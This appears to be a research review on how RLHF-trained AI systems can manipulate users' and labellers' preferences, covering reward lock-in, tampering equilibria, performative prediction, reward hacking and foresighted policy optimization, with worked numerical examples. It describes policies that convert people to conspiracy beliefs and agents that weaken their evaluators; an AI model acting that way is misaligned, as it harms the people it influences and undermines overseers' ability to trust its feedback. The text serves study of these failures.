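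The initial-reward objective gives the agent no credit for making Bob easier to please. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when developers collect his feedback, the best policy keeps him one and converts him again if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Retraining the reward model may not end it, because Bob would repeat that he wants conspiracy theories. If showing them to him counts as manipulation, this is a tampering equilibrium that more feedback from Bob cannot reveal. The objective can also sacrifice the person's later happiness. For example, the agent keeps Derek a poet to serve an ambition he no longer has, even though he scores that life at −10 a step.

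Natural shifts reward avoids some lock-in by following the preference changes that would have happened without the AI. It doesn't reward helping someone improve beyond those changes, and it still pushes Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the AI. Constrained real-time reward forbids the agent from making preferences differ from what they would have been without it. In most of the paper's examples, this leaves the agent with nothing to do, and it would also rule out a tutor or therapist whose purpose is to change people.

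With myopic reward, an agent gains nothing by changing Bob's preferences now so that it can please him later. But some influence raises reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click today even though it leaves the user disillusioned. And if Bob already believes conspiracy theories, a myopic system will keep showing them to him.

Privileged reward works if designers choose the right state of mind, but they cannot identify it from the scores. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana doesn't want to be nudged, but energised Diana wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The four scores are the same as those in Bob's table. Someone who sides with natural Bob may well side with energised Diana, yet any rule that uses only the scores and probabilities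 must treat the two cases alike.

### The cost of avoiding dubious influence

The last objective, ParetoUD, tries to avoid choosing between the person's selves. It first requires a policy, π, to be "unambiguously desirable", which means that

average total under R_θ with π ≥ average total under R_θ with inaction, for every θ

Among the policies that pass, it accepts only those for which no alternative would be better for one self without being worse for another. This permits some influence. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is best, but they and present Taylor all agree that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career. With Bob and Diana, only inaction passes.

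Inaction always passes the first test of this criterion, but it fails the second in Taylor's case. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) therefore overstates the problem when it objects that the criterion is close to trivial because inaction always satisfies it. The paper's practical worry still holds, since the more a person's possible selves disagree, the less the agent is allowed to do.

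Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off. They can permit only clearly beneficial influence and risk an assistant that does almost nothing, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk permitting harmful ones. The small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. In these examples, designers know every reward function and how each action changes it, so better measurement alone would not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without having settled the theory.

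Holding preferences still also has a cost, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model for a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant keeps a model of its user's values and pulls the user towards it, while the user also learns from a changing environment. Leaving out random exploration and the pull of neighbours, the rules at each step are

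change in user's values = w × (environment − user) + α × (assistant's model − user)

change in assistant's model = λ × (user − assistant's model)

Here w is how fast the user learns, α is how strongly the assistant influences the user, and λ is how fast the assistant updates its model of the user. If the environment shifts by v at every step, the user eventually trails it by (v/w) × (1 + α/λ). Without the assistant, the lag would be v/w. The assistant doubles the lag if α equals λ, and makes it five times as large if α is four times λ. The assistant has this effect because its model of the user is out of date, even though it has no values of its own to promote.

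In the model, people use an assistant more when its picture of them matches their values. User and assistant can therefore agree closely, and use can stay high, even as their values become a poor fit for the environment. Tomašev and colleagues recommend alignment that adapts over time, but they measure success by how well values fit an environment that has a best set of values at any moment. They say they are not making an ethical prescription, so the model can show that values are lagging but not whether a change would be legitimate.

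### When the changed person approves

Converted Bob sincerely approves of what the AI did, but this is weak evidence that the change was acceptable, because the change produced his approval. Natural Bob's disapproval doesn't show that the change was wrong either, because tired Diana disapproves too. If the influence was manipulation, it must be for some reason other than Bob's approval or disapproval.

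One answer is that the person never agreed to it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) contrasts manipulation with self-development, which people seek for themselves. People have preferences about how their preferences change, and manipulation lacks their permission, even if they know it is happening. Bob gave no permission, but Diana might have given hers by signing up for the trainer on an energetic day. However, many philosophers think that manipulation undermines consent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes, so we would need to know what manipulation is before we could use consent to identify it. An assistant could first change what Alice is willing to permit, then stay within her permission. Even free consent doesn't guarantee a good result, since Derek would gladly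 agree to become a poet.

Another answer relies on the person's considered judgement. Carroll and colleagues discuss a test from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein, under which a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that an illegitimate nudge may have changed how people judge it, and proposes that people should approve of a nudge both before and after. ParetoUD generalises Pettigrew's test, and both would forbid nudging Diana.

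A more demanding version requires reasons for the approval. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) suggests that a new value may count as an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one. This could rule out Bob's conversion and allow Diana's nudge. The main objection is that somebody must decide what counts as an error, and converted Bob will say that his new beliefs corrected one. Ordinary changes of mind raise the same problem. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people whose moral preferences shifted over a series of kidney-allocation decisions. Their later choices deserve more weight if they were still working out what they thought, but their earlier choices may deserve more if they had stopped considering all the information.

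Other accounts judge the means of influence. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. On this view, an AI that gave Bob sound arguments would not be manipulating him, whatever he came to believe. Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence, which would exclude nagging and guilt trips because they happen openly. It is also hard to say which influences engage reflection. Patients may be more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent fatality rate, and even a surgeon who gives both figures has to put one first.

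Every chatbot reply influences its reader somehow, but that doesn't justify training a chatbot to find whichever influence earns the best ratings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar argument about nudging, which some defenders say isn't manipulative when used deliberately, because such influence is unavoidable. Passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival candidate out of the door on the way to a job interview.

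These accounts are even harder to apply to a trained policy. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. A policy may have no thoughts about norms. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) therefore also considers whether the system has an incentive to change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences, which designers can look for without knowing what the system intends. But an incentive alone doesn't make influence manipulative, since a tutor rewarded for pupils' progress also has an incentive to change them.

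Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if the person's reward functions develop differently from how they would have if the agent had done nothing. This definition avoids questions about the agent's intention, but it doesn't evaluate the influence. If Bob's friends would have converted him anyway, the natural shifts objective would reward the AI for serving what Bob wants after his conversion. Designers must also decide what doing nothing means. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use a feed of the kind of news that readers vote up as the baseline, and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones, but comparison with a baseline can't show which changes are legitimate.

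Kanwal and Tran propose a system that combines several standards. It maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over time, but only through policies that satisfy certain constraints. One limits conflict between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. Another limits how much the person would object to the whole course of events when looking back from their final state. A thoroughly converted Bob could pass both because he would have no inner conflict and no regrets. Kanwal and Tran also want preferences to stay grounded in accurate beliefs and protected from manipulation, and those requirements would have to exclude Bob's case. Each constraint they formalise has a tolerance, such as the maximum acceptable regret, which designers would have to set without relying only on the approval of people the system has already changed.

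## Theory: stable points of repeated retraining, and how they differ from ordinary reward hacking

Whether retraining leads to a tampering equilibrium depends on how strongly exposure changes the labellers and on where the system starts. An example with invented numbers shows both effects.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a question honestly or manipulatively, and each comparison shows a labeller one answer of each kind. Let q be the manipulative share of the answers labellers have seen recently. The log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) that they choose the manipulative answer are −3 + 6q. Labellers therefore choose it 5 per cent of the time if they have seen only honest answers, rising to 95 per cent if they have seen only manipulative ones. The 6 is the influence coefficient, which measures how strongly exposure changes their choices.

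The reward model fits these choices exactly, so the manipulative answer's lead in score is also −3 + 6q. Developers then train the policy with a KL penalty of weight 1, from a reference policy that gives each answer half the time. The odds of a manipulative answer become e^(−3 + 6q) to 1, which makes its share

next q = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6q))

Here are two runs of the loop, one starting at 40 per cent and the other at 60.

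| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Higher start | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The runs settle near a share of 0.07 or 0.93. A share of exactly 0.5 would also stay the same from round to round, but any small departure from it grows by about half each round. Near 0.07 or 0.93, a small departure shrinks to about 40 per cent of its size each round.

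The state at 0.93 is a tampering equilibrium. The reward model scores the manipulative answer 2.58 points above the honest one and predicts that labellers will choose it 93 per cent of the time, which they do. Refitting the reward model gives the same 2.58-point gap, and training against it gives the same policy.

Two stable states can exist only if the influence is strong. The curve that turns q into next q is S-shaped, and its slope never exceeds a quarter of the influence coefficient. If the coefficient is below 4, the slope is below 1 everywhere, so each round brings any two starting points closer together and they converge to the same value. With a coefficient of 3, for example, the share settles at 6 per cent from any start. A coefficient above 4 allows a second stable state but doesn't guarantee one. With the baseline at −3, the second state appears only when the coefficient reaches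 about 5.5.

A stronger KL penalty has a similar effect. A weight of 2 halves the effective coefficient to 3 and leaves one stable state, so the loop no longer locks in. But the chatbot still manipulates half the time in that state, because the penalty pulls the policy towards a reference that does the same. A less manipulative reference helps more. If the reference policy is manipulative one time in ten and the weight is 1, the only stable share is below 1 per cent. If developers instead adopt the latest policy as the new reference after every round, the run that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.73, 0.92 and 0.99, and approaches 1.

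### Stable models and optimal models

The general theory of such loops comes from work on predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the data that result from using a model with parameters θ, and distinguish two goals:

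- θ is performatively stable if no other model fits D(θ) better.
- θ is performatively optimal if its loss on D(θ) is at least as low as every other model's loss on the data that the other model would produce.

A stable model is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. Finding an optimal model requires knowing how the data would change if each alternative model were used instead.

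Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Let X be a visible feature, either +1 or −1. The forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + θX. With numbers chosen for simplicity, the actual chance is 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2θX. The stable θ is 0.25. When X is +1, this model forecasts a 75 per cent chance of heads, which matches the actual chance. The optimal θ is one third. For the same X, it forecasts 83 per cent, but the actual chance is 77 per cent. The optimal forecast is exaggerated, but its average squared error is lower because it makes the coin more predictable.

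A reward model could likewise reduce its error by making people easier to predict, much as the assistant in the first section makes its user dependent on games. Neither concept refers to what the designers intended. In the two-answer example, the reward models at 0.07 and 0.93 are equally accurate, since each correctly predicts that labellers will choose one kind of answer 93 per cent of the time. The example is symmetrical, so every reward model that favours honesty has an equally accurate counterpart that favours manipulation, and predictive accuracy gives developers no reason to prefer the honest state.

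### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions. The data must respond only gradually to changes in the model. They call a system ε-sensitive if moving the parameters by some distance moves the data by at most ε times that distance. The loss must also be smooth, so that its slope doesn't change abruptly, and strongly convex, so that it curves upwards around a clear minimum. Each round then multiplies the distance between any two models by at most

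sensitivity × smoothness / convexity

If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining leads to the same stable model from any starting point. With a factor of 0.5, the distance to that model at least halves every round. In the two-answer example, a quarter of the influence coefficient plays the same role.

The result can fail if any one condition is missing. In one counterexample, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable model exists. A stable model exists if the data respond gradually, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters stay within a bounded region. Even then, retraining may not find it. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the definition to mixtures of models and gives a stability result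 that holds however the data respond to deployment.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under strong convexity, the distance between stable and optimal models is bounded, and that the bound shrinks as the data become less sensitive to the model. This is reassuring for a bank that wants accurate forecasts, but less so for RLHF, where a reward model may accurately predict labellers' choices that the policy has distorted.

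### Policies that change their own rewards

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) applies the same ideas to agents. In its model, the deployed policy can change both the rewards and the way the environment responds to actions. A policy is stable if it gets the most reward of any policy in the environment it has produced. It is optimal if it gets the most reward when every policy is evaluated in the environment that policy would produce.

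An example with two actions, *a* and *b*, shows that a stable policy can receive less reward than an unstable one. If a policy chooses *a* with probability θ, then *a* gives a reward of 0.5 − εθ and *b* gives 0.5 + εθ. Always choosing *b* is stable and averages 0.5 per step. With ε at 0.2, a policy that chooses *a* 25% of the time averages 0.525, because choosing *a* raises the reward for *b*. But this policy isn't stable. Under it, *b* gives 0.55 and *a* gives 0.45, so retraining leads the policy to stop choosing *a*, and the average reward falls back to 0.5.

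Manipulation can also produce a higher performative value. In the previous section's example, suppose Bob's state of mind depends on the policy in use. Leaving him alone is stable because natural Bob prefers it, and showing him conspiracy theories is stable because converted Bob prefers that. Converting him has the higher performative value, at 100 per step compared with 10 for leaving him alone. A search for the performatively optimal policy therefore credits the agent for changing Bob, which ordinary retraining does not.

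Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy for a modified objective, which subtracts a penalty for concentrating on a few states and actions. The penalty's strength, λ, must satisfy

λ > 12 × S^1.5 × (2ε_r + 5S × ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

Here S is the number of states, ε_r and ε_p measure how sensitive the rewards and the environment's responses are to the policy, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future reward counts. Even with a single state, fixed environment responses and γ = 0.9, λ must exceed 240,000 times ε_r. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so weaker penalties could also work.

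Later papers extended the result to gradually changing environments, large numbers of states, corrupted data and several competing agents. Chen and Huang (2025) say in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* that these papers all still aimed at stable policies. Chen and Huang give the first algorithm that provably approaches the optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps, again provided that a penalty is strong enough relative to the environment's sensitivity. It changes the policy slightly in random directions, measures how each version performs in the environment that version produces, and moves towards the better versions. Halving the permitted error requires roughly sixteen times as many measurements. In a system that learns from people, each measurement could mean deploying a policy for long enough to change their preferences.

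### Why ordinary RLHF falls outside the guarantees

In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues apply performative prediction to iterated RLHF, where the data are the policy's replies after training against the reward model. Perdomo and colleagues' theorem would guarantee convergence if the replies changed only gradually with the reward model. Wolf and colleagues argue that in general they don't, because a small change in the scores can greatly change which policy is best.

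The effect can be large when the KL penalty has a small weight. With a weight of 1, giving one reply an extra 0.001 points of reward raises its odds by 0.1 per cent. Wolf and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001 in their experiments, and under exact optimisation the same increase would multiply the odds by e^10, or about 22,000. Real training stops well before the exact optimum, which reduces the effect, but nobody has shown that it reduces it enough. Neural networks generally violate the convexity condition as well.

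This argument means that RLHF is not guaranteed to converge, but it may still do so. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the learned reward models came closer to the labeller's standard over four rounds. Wolf and colleagues add that a stable reward model would not be over-optimised, since it would still be the best fit to the replies produced by training against it. That conclusion depends on the labeller being fixed. If the policy can change the labellers, as in the two-answer example, a stable reward model can fit its data perfectly while the policy manipulates 93 per cent of the time.

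A more optimistic result comes from Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, which allows a model's influence to be arbitrarily strong. Hardt considers a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives the videos with high predictions more prominence. Watch time then depends partly on quality, which the platform cannot change, and partly on the prediction:

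average watch time = a × quality + b × prediction

The platform retrains on the resulting data, with a penalty of strength δ on large predictions. Its next prediction is

(a × quality + b × prediction) / (1 + δ)

Suppose a is 1 and b is 3. Without a penalty, each round triples the distance from the stable point, and predictions grow without limit. With δ at 6, each round multiplies that distance by 3/7, and the predictions settle at a quarter of quality. Actual watch time is then 1.75 times quality, so the predictions are far too low, but they rank the videos correctly. Hardt proves that a strong enough penalty always leads to predictions proportional to quality when b is positive and quality has some effect.

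This model also has a stable point that is accurate but undesirable. With b at 3 and no penalty, it predicts minus half of each video's quality. A platform that adopted it would rank the best videos lowest, and its predictions would come true, since quality minus 1.5 times quality is minus half of quality. Ordinary retraining moves away from this point. But Hardt also shows that three successive models are enough to calculate b and the stable point, so a platform could adopt it directly. If b is greater than 1, the platform should first check whether the ranking is reversed.

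Hardt's reassuring result assumes a linear relationship between the deployed prediction and the next one. The two-answer example doesn't meet this assumption because the policy's share responds to the reward model along an S-shaped curve. Influence is strong in the middle of the curve and weakens near the ends, so the loop can amplify a small lead and then settle at either extreme.

### Tastes that follow the model

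A model with many possible outputs can have many such resting places. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study a generator that learns from the outputs its users select, while the users' tastes drift towards what it generates. Each item, such as a type of image, has a list of features. A user's taste is a list of the same kind, and an item's reward measures how well the two match. There is no separate reward model, so the users' tastes play that part. Two rules describe each round:

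new share of an item = (1 − η) × its share of the reference data + η × its old share × H

new tastes = (1 − s) × old tastes + s × average features of the new output

Here η is the fraction of training data that users picked from the model's own output, and the rest is reference data, such as real photographs. H measures how strongly users' choices increase an item's share, and s is how fast tastes drift. When users choose from many candidates, H is proportional to e^(τ × reward), where τ is the sharpness of their choices. If η is also 1, the update is the same as in KL-penalised training that adopts the latest policy as its reference every round, with a penalty weight of 1/τ.

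Without reference data, any item can become a locked-in equilibrium. Once the model generates only that item, users have nothing else to choose, so the next training set contains only that item. Users' tastes drift until they match it, and then neither the model nor their tastes change. A model that generates several items stays unchanged only if all of them earn equal reward.

Wei and colleagues also prove how large an initial advantage guarantees lock-in. Their theorem requires that the item already dominate the output and that tastes already be close to its features. For items with no features in common, a sharpness of 5 and users who choose from very many candidates, the item's share of the output must be above 87.5 per cent. If users choose between only two candidates, as in ordinary RLHF, the required share rises above 99.996 per cent. These thresholds are sufficient, but much smaller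 advantages may also lead to lock-in. The theorem also requires every other item to have different features, because if two items look the same to users, the output can shift from one to the other without any change in reward.

Reference data can remove the alternative equilibria because it adds the same mixture in every round, however popular one item has become. If it makes up enough of the training data, each round brings any two combinations of output and tastes closer together, and all of them approach a single equilibrium. However, the proof allows user-picked outputs to make up only about one training example in ten billion at a sharpness of 5. The limit is 0.3 per cent at a sharpness of 1, and one sixth even if users choose almost at random. The authors acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

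In the experiments, far less reference data had a strong effect. Wei and colleagues used an image generator, ten categories of picture, and a formula in place of users. In each of 20 rounds, the model generated 10,000 images, the formula selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the model further. Sharpness was 5, and tastes drifted by 1 per cent per round. Without reference data, when the simulated users started out liking only airplanes, airplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to more than 95 per cent. When the users started out liking only cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90 per cent reference data, the output stayed close to an even mix from both starting points. With 50 per cent, airplanes levelled off at around half of the output, while the theory predicts about 55 per cent if tastes stay fixed.

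A second image generator shifted more slowly, with airplanes reaching about 59 per cent of its output after ten rounds in each of three runs. The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on four categories of news. Without reference data, sports exceeded 90 per cent of its output by the tenth round. But GPT-2 didn't produce equal shares of the four categories even when it trained only on reference data split equally among them, and the shares fluctuated between rounds.

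The experiments support the prediction that selection can lock in an initial preference. They are weaker evidence about changing preferences, because after 20 rounds of 1 per cent drift the original tastes still carried 82 per cent of the weight. In a run with much faster drift, airplanes came to dominate the output more slowly, since tastes first followed the mixed output and became less specific. A feed full of airplanes is also not manipulation if users wanted airplanes all along. The equations apply to manipulation only if one of the items is a manipulative kind of answer and exposure makes people like it more.

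Wei and colleagues also developed a way to choose reference data that preserves particular kinds of output at low cost. For images, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to remain at least 8 per cent of the output. When evenly mixed reference data made up half the training set, all four fell below that target. Data chosen by their method met the target while making up only a third of the training set, though simulated collection costs were 7 per cent higher. For news, their method produced 14 per cent world news, slightly below the target of 15 per cent.

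In RLHF, labels from people whom the policy hasn't influenced could have a similar effect. Suppose the two-answer loop is stuck at 93 per cent manipulative answers, and developers start taking one label in five from people who have never seen one. The reward model is fitted to the pooled labels, and the manipulative share falls to 75 per cent after one round, 43 per cent after five and 9 per cent after nine. This assumes that the other labellers' preferences depend only on what they have seen recently. If people stay persuaded for longer, recovery would take longer or require more outside labels.

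### Telling a tampering equilibrium from reward hacking

Suppose a reward model scores the manipulative answer 2.58 points above the honest one, and the policy gives it 93 per cent of the time. The policy's answers would look the same under ordinary reward hacking and a tampering equilibrium. In ordinary reward hacking, the labellers' standards are fixed and honest. If their log-odds of choosing the manipulative answer stay at −3, they will choose it in only 5 per cent of new comparisons. The reward model predicted 93 per cent, so the error is obvious, and one round of retraining cuts the policy's manipulative share to 5 per cent. In a tampering equilibrium, exposure has shifted the labellers' preferences, so they choose the manipulative answer 93 per cent of the time and retraining produces an identical reward model.

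*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces over-optimisation to the mismatch between the replies a reward model learned from and those it later scores, and shows that standard RLHF may miss the best policy even with unlimited training data. To correct this, it weights the comparisons so that they better represent the current policy's replies. This can help when the labels are sound but cover the wrong mix of replies, though it can't correct labels that the policy has distorted.

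| Reward model | Do fresh labels contradict it? | Does retraining repair it? | What does an outside check show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed and frozen | Yes, on the replies it overrates | Nobody retrains it, so the error remains; retraining on honest labels could repair it | High scores for poor work |
| Retrained with honest labels | Yes at first, then less as it improves | Mostly; Wolf and colleagues still found slight over-optimisation after four rounds | Scores that increasingly match quality |
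| Retrained with influenced labels, at a tampering equilibrium | No, because the labellers now share its preference | No, retraining reproduces it | High scores and approving labels for poor work |

An outside check is a source of truth about quality that the policy can neither influence nor train against. For the damp patch on the ceiling, it could be what a roofer finds after opening up the roof. Developers can use such a check to find out that the labels are wrong, but not why. Labellers who already preferred blunt answers before using the chatbot would also agree with a reward model that favours blunt answers, and retraining wouldn't help in that case either. To find out whether the policy caused the preference, developers would need to compare labellers who have seen its answers with similar people who haven't, or with the same labellers before they saw them.

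The word "equilibrium" can also describe reward hacking itself. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use it for an agent's best response to an evaluator that never changes. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, but the evaluator measures only some of them. The agent acts as if each aspect had the weight

λ × evaluator's weight + (1 − λ) × true weight

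where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which evaluation drives its behaviour instead of the designers' goals. An unmeasured aspect has an evaluator's weight of zero, so the agent neglects it.

An evaluator might measure only one of two equally important aspects and give it its true weight. If λ is 0.5, the agent then values the measured aspect twice as much as the other. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 80 per cent of its effort into the measured aspect and 20 per cent into the other. Total quality is about 5 per cent lower than with an even split, which would be best. Wang and Huang's distortion index is each aspect's effective weight divided by its true weight. Designers could in principle calculate it before deployment to predict what the agent will neglect.

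They also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because designers must evaluate how the tools work together as well as each tool alone. If every pair of tools adds one aspect of quality, ten tools involve at least 55 aspects and twenty involve at least 210. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the fraction of aspects measured approaches zero.

An equilibrium of ordinary reward hacking persists because the evaluator leaves out some aspect of the agent's behaviour, and designers can improve the outcome by measuring that aspect accurately. At a tampering equilibrium, the evaluator may already measure the relevant aspect, but through people whose judgement of that aspect has changed. For example, asking them more questions about honesty won't help if they now consider manipulative answers honest.

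Wang and Huang consider agents that weaken their evaluators, for example by producing work that is harder to assess. They conjecture that once an agent is capable enough, it will start to put effort into this, because extra effort on the task brings diminishing returns. Beyond that threshold, greater capability could make outcomes worse for the designers. Their argument is only partial, because they haven't proved that the benefit of weakening the evaluator behaves as the argument requires. The two-answer loop needs no such threshold. Its policy directs no effort at the labellers, and it reaches 93 per cent only because each round of training increases the share of answers the labellers have come to prefer.

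## Theory: whether looking ahead makes the loop safer or worse

In the two-answer loop, each round of training treats the reward model as fixed, even though the policy's answers will shape the next reward model. Developers could instead train the policy to take that effect into account. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) argues that they should, because ignoring the effect encourages the policy to exploit the reward model's errors. This is compatible with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that an agent which anticipates its influence on a riggable learning process will exploit it, because the policy in Gauthier, Bach and Jordan's setup can't change the labels that its answers receive.

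### A game in which the policy moves first

Gauthier and colleagues model iterated RLHF as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The leader is the policy, with parameters θ. The follower is the reward model, whose parameters, φ, take whatever values best fit the labels on the policy's replies. Call that best fit φ*(θ), and let J(θ, φ) be the usual training objective, the average score minus the KL penalty. A leader that anticipates the response maximises

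F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

Changing θ affects F in two ways, so its gradient, which gives the direction of steepest increase, has two parts:

dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + ∂J/∂φ × dφ*/dθ

The first part is the usual policy gradient, which makes high-scoring replies more likely. The second is the steering term, which accounts for how a change in the policy changes the reward model's training data, and therefore φ* and the scores. Ordinary training leaves this term out.

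To calculate it, let L(θ, φ) be the reward model's average error on the policy's replies. At the best fit, the slope of L with respect to φ is zero. When θ changes, φ* must move just enough to keep the slope at zero, which gives

dφ*/dθ = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ × ∂²L/∂φ∂θ

This doesn't reveal which replies do the steering. For that, Gauthier and colleagues use influence functions, a tool from statistics that measures how a fitted model's parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly more. If ℓ(x, y) is the reward model's error on reply y to prompt x, the influence of that reply is

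I(x, y) = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ × ∂ℓ(x, y)/∂φ

Training the policy makes some replies more common and others rarer. The resulting shift in φ* is the sum of the replies' influences, each weighted by the change in that reply's probability. The steering term therefore works like an addition to each reply's score:

effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here g is the average of ∂r/∂φ over the policy's replies, which is the direction φ would have to move to raise their average score. A reply earns a bonus if training the reward model on it moves φ in that direction, and a penalty if training moves φ the opposite way.

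A reward model that gives every reply the same score, c, illustrates the formula. If developers fit it by minimising squared error, c is the average true quality of the policy's replies. The usual gradient is zero apart from the KL penalty, since no reply outscores another. But if the policy writes slightly more replies of quality U, c changes in proportion to U − c, so the effective reward is c + (U − c) = U. A policy that looks ahead therefore has an incentive to write good replies even though the reward model scores them no higher than bad ones, because good replies raise the score that all its replies will get.

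### What happens without the steering term

A reward model's score is a reply's true quality plus some error. Ordinary training can't separate the two, so the policy moves partly towards replies that the reward model overrates. Retraining may correct those scores, but by then the policy may have moved on to other overrated replies. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure "alignment collapse".

They prove it happens in a simplified case. The policy outputs a list of numbers, y, and the reward model scores it by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. A penalty on large outputs replaces the KL penalty. The policy's best output is then proportional to the list of weights, w. Retraining on that output adds a multiple of it to w or subtracts one, which changes the length of w but not its direction. If w starts 20 degrees away from the ideal output, it will still be 20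 degrees away after a thousand rounds, because the policy never produces an output that would reveal the mistake. The policy also overshoots the best output in that direction.

A policy that anticipated a complete refit would avoid this trap. After the refit, any output it chose would receive a score equal to its true quality, so it would do best by moving towards the ideal output.

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the missing term back, a method they call foresighted policy optimization (FPO). The exact term requires inverting an enormous matrix, so they replace it with an approximation. For a reward model trained on squared error, the approximate correction is

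−(r − U) × ‖∂r/∂φ‖²

The last factor measures how sensitive the score is to the reward model's parameters. Suppose one reply has a score of 5 but a true quality of 3, while another has a score of 4 and a true quality of 6. If the sensitivity factor times the weight on the correction is 0.5, the first reply's effective score falls to 4 and the second's rises to 5, so the policy now favors the better reply.

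This "relaxed" version requires U, which developers usually don't know. A "lookahead" version replaces the correction with the change in a reply's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered the score, the method assumes that the reward model still overrates the reply.

### Tests of foresighted training

In the first neural-network test, each output was a list of ten numbers, and true quality peaked at one known point. The reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units and learned from the 50 most recent outputs. Over 4,000 rounds, ordinary training approached the peak and then drifted away, while relaxed FPO settled close to it. The result held across five random seeds.

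Ordinary training also did much better when the researchers changed the reward model instead of the policy's objective. Hidden layers of 256 units largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping every past output in the training data let ordinary training approach the peak, although storing 500 outputs instead of 1 didn't consistently help. Pooling comparisons from all rounds also worked better in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Omitting the steering term is therefore harmful mainly when the reward model is too simple or forgets too much. If the reward model fits every reply's true quality exactly, each influence is zero, so omitting the term makes no difference.

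The theory also assumes that the reward model's error is strongly convex. In this test, the error curved downwards in at least one direction at all 81 points the researchers checked. The approximate correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the one calculated with the full matrix (average cosine similarity 0.956, where 1 means identical directions).

The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short replies to a prompt, and the method under test selected one to train on. A frozen copy of the original Llama model was the "oracle", whose preferences counted as true. It compared the selected reply with one of its own and labelled which it preferred, and the reward model learned from that label. Only the reward model's last layer could change, which limited its capacity.

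After training, the policies answered all 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers without knowing which policy wrote them.

| Comparison | First wins | Second wins | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO vs ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO vs ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
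| Relaxed FPO vs lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version's advantage can't be attributed to foresight alone, because its correction used the oracle's preferences about all eight candidates, while ordinary training got a label only for the reply it had selected. Developers who had true preferences for every candidate could simply choose the best one.

The oracle also measured quality narrowly, by the probability that the original Llama model assigned to a reply's words. The correction therefore tended to favour replies that the original model might have written, and some of the gain may have come from keeping the policy close to its starting point. The comparisons leave out the original model, so they can't show whether this happened.

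Some of the gain may also reflect caution. The judge was instructed to penalise confident falsehoods, and the relaxed policy declined to answer in several published examples. When asked about a Gulf state called "the United what?", it had no suggestion, while both other policies correctly named the United Arab Emirates.

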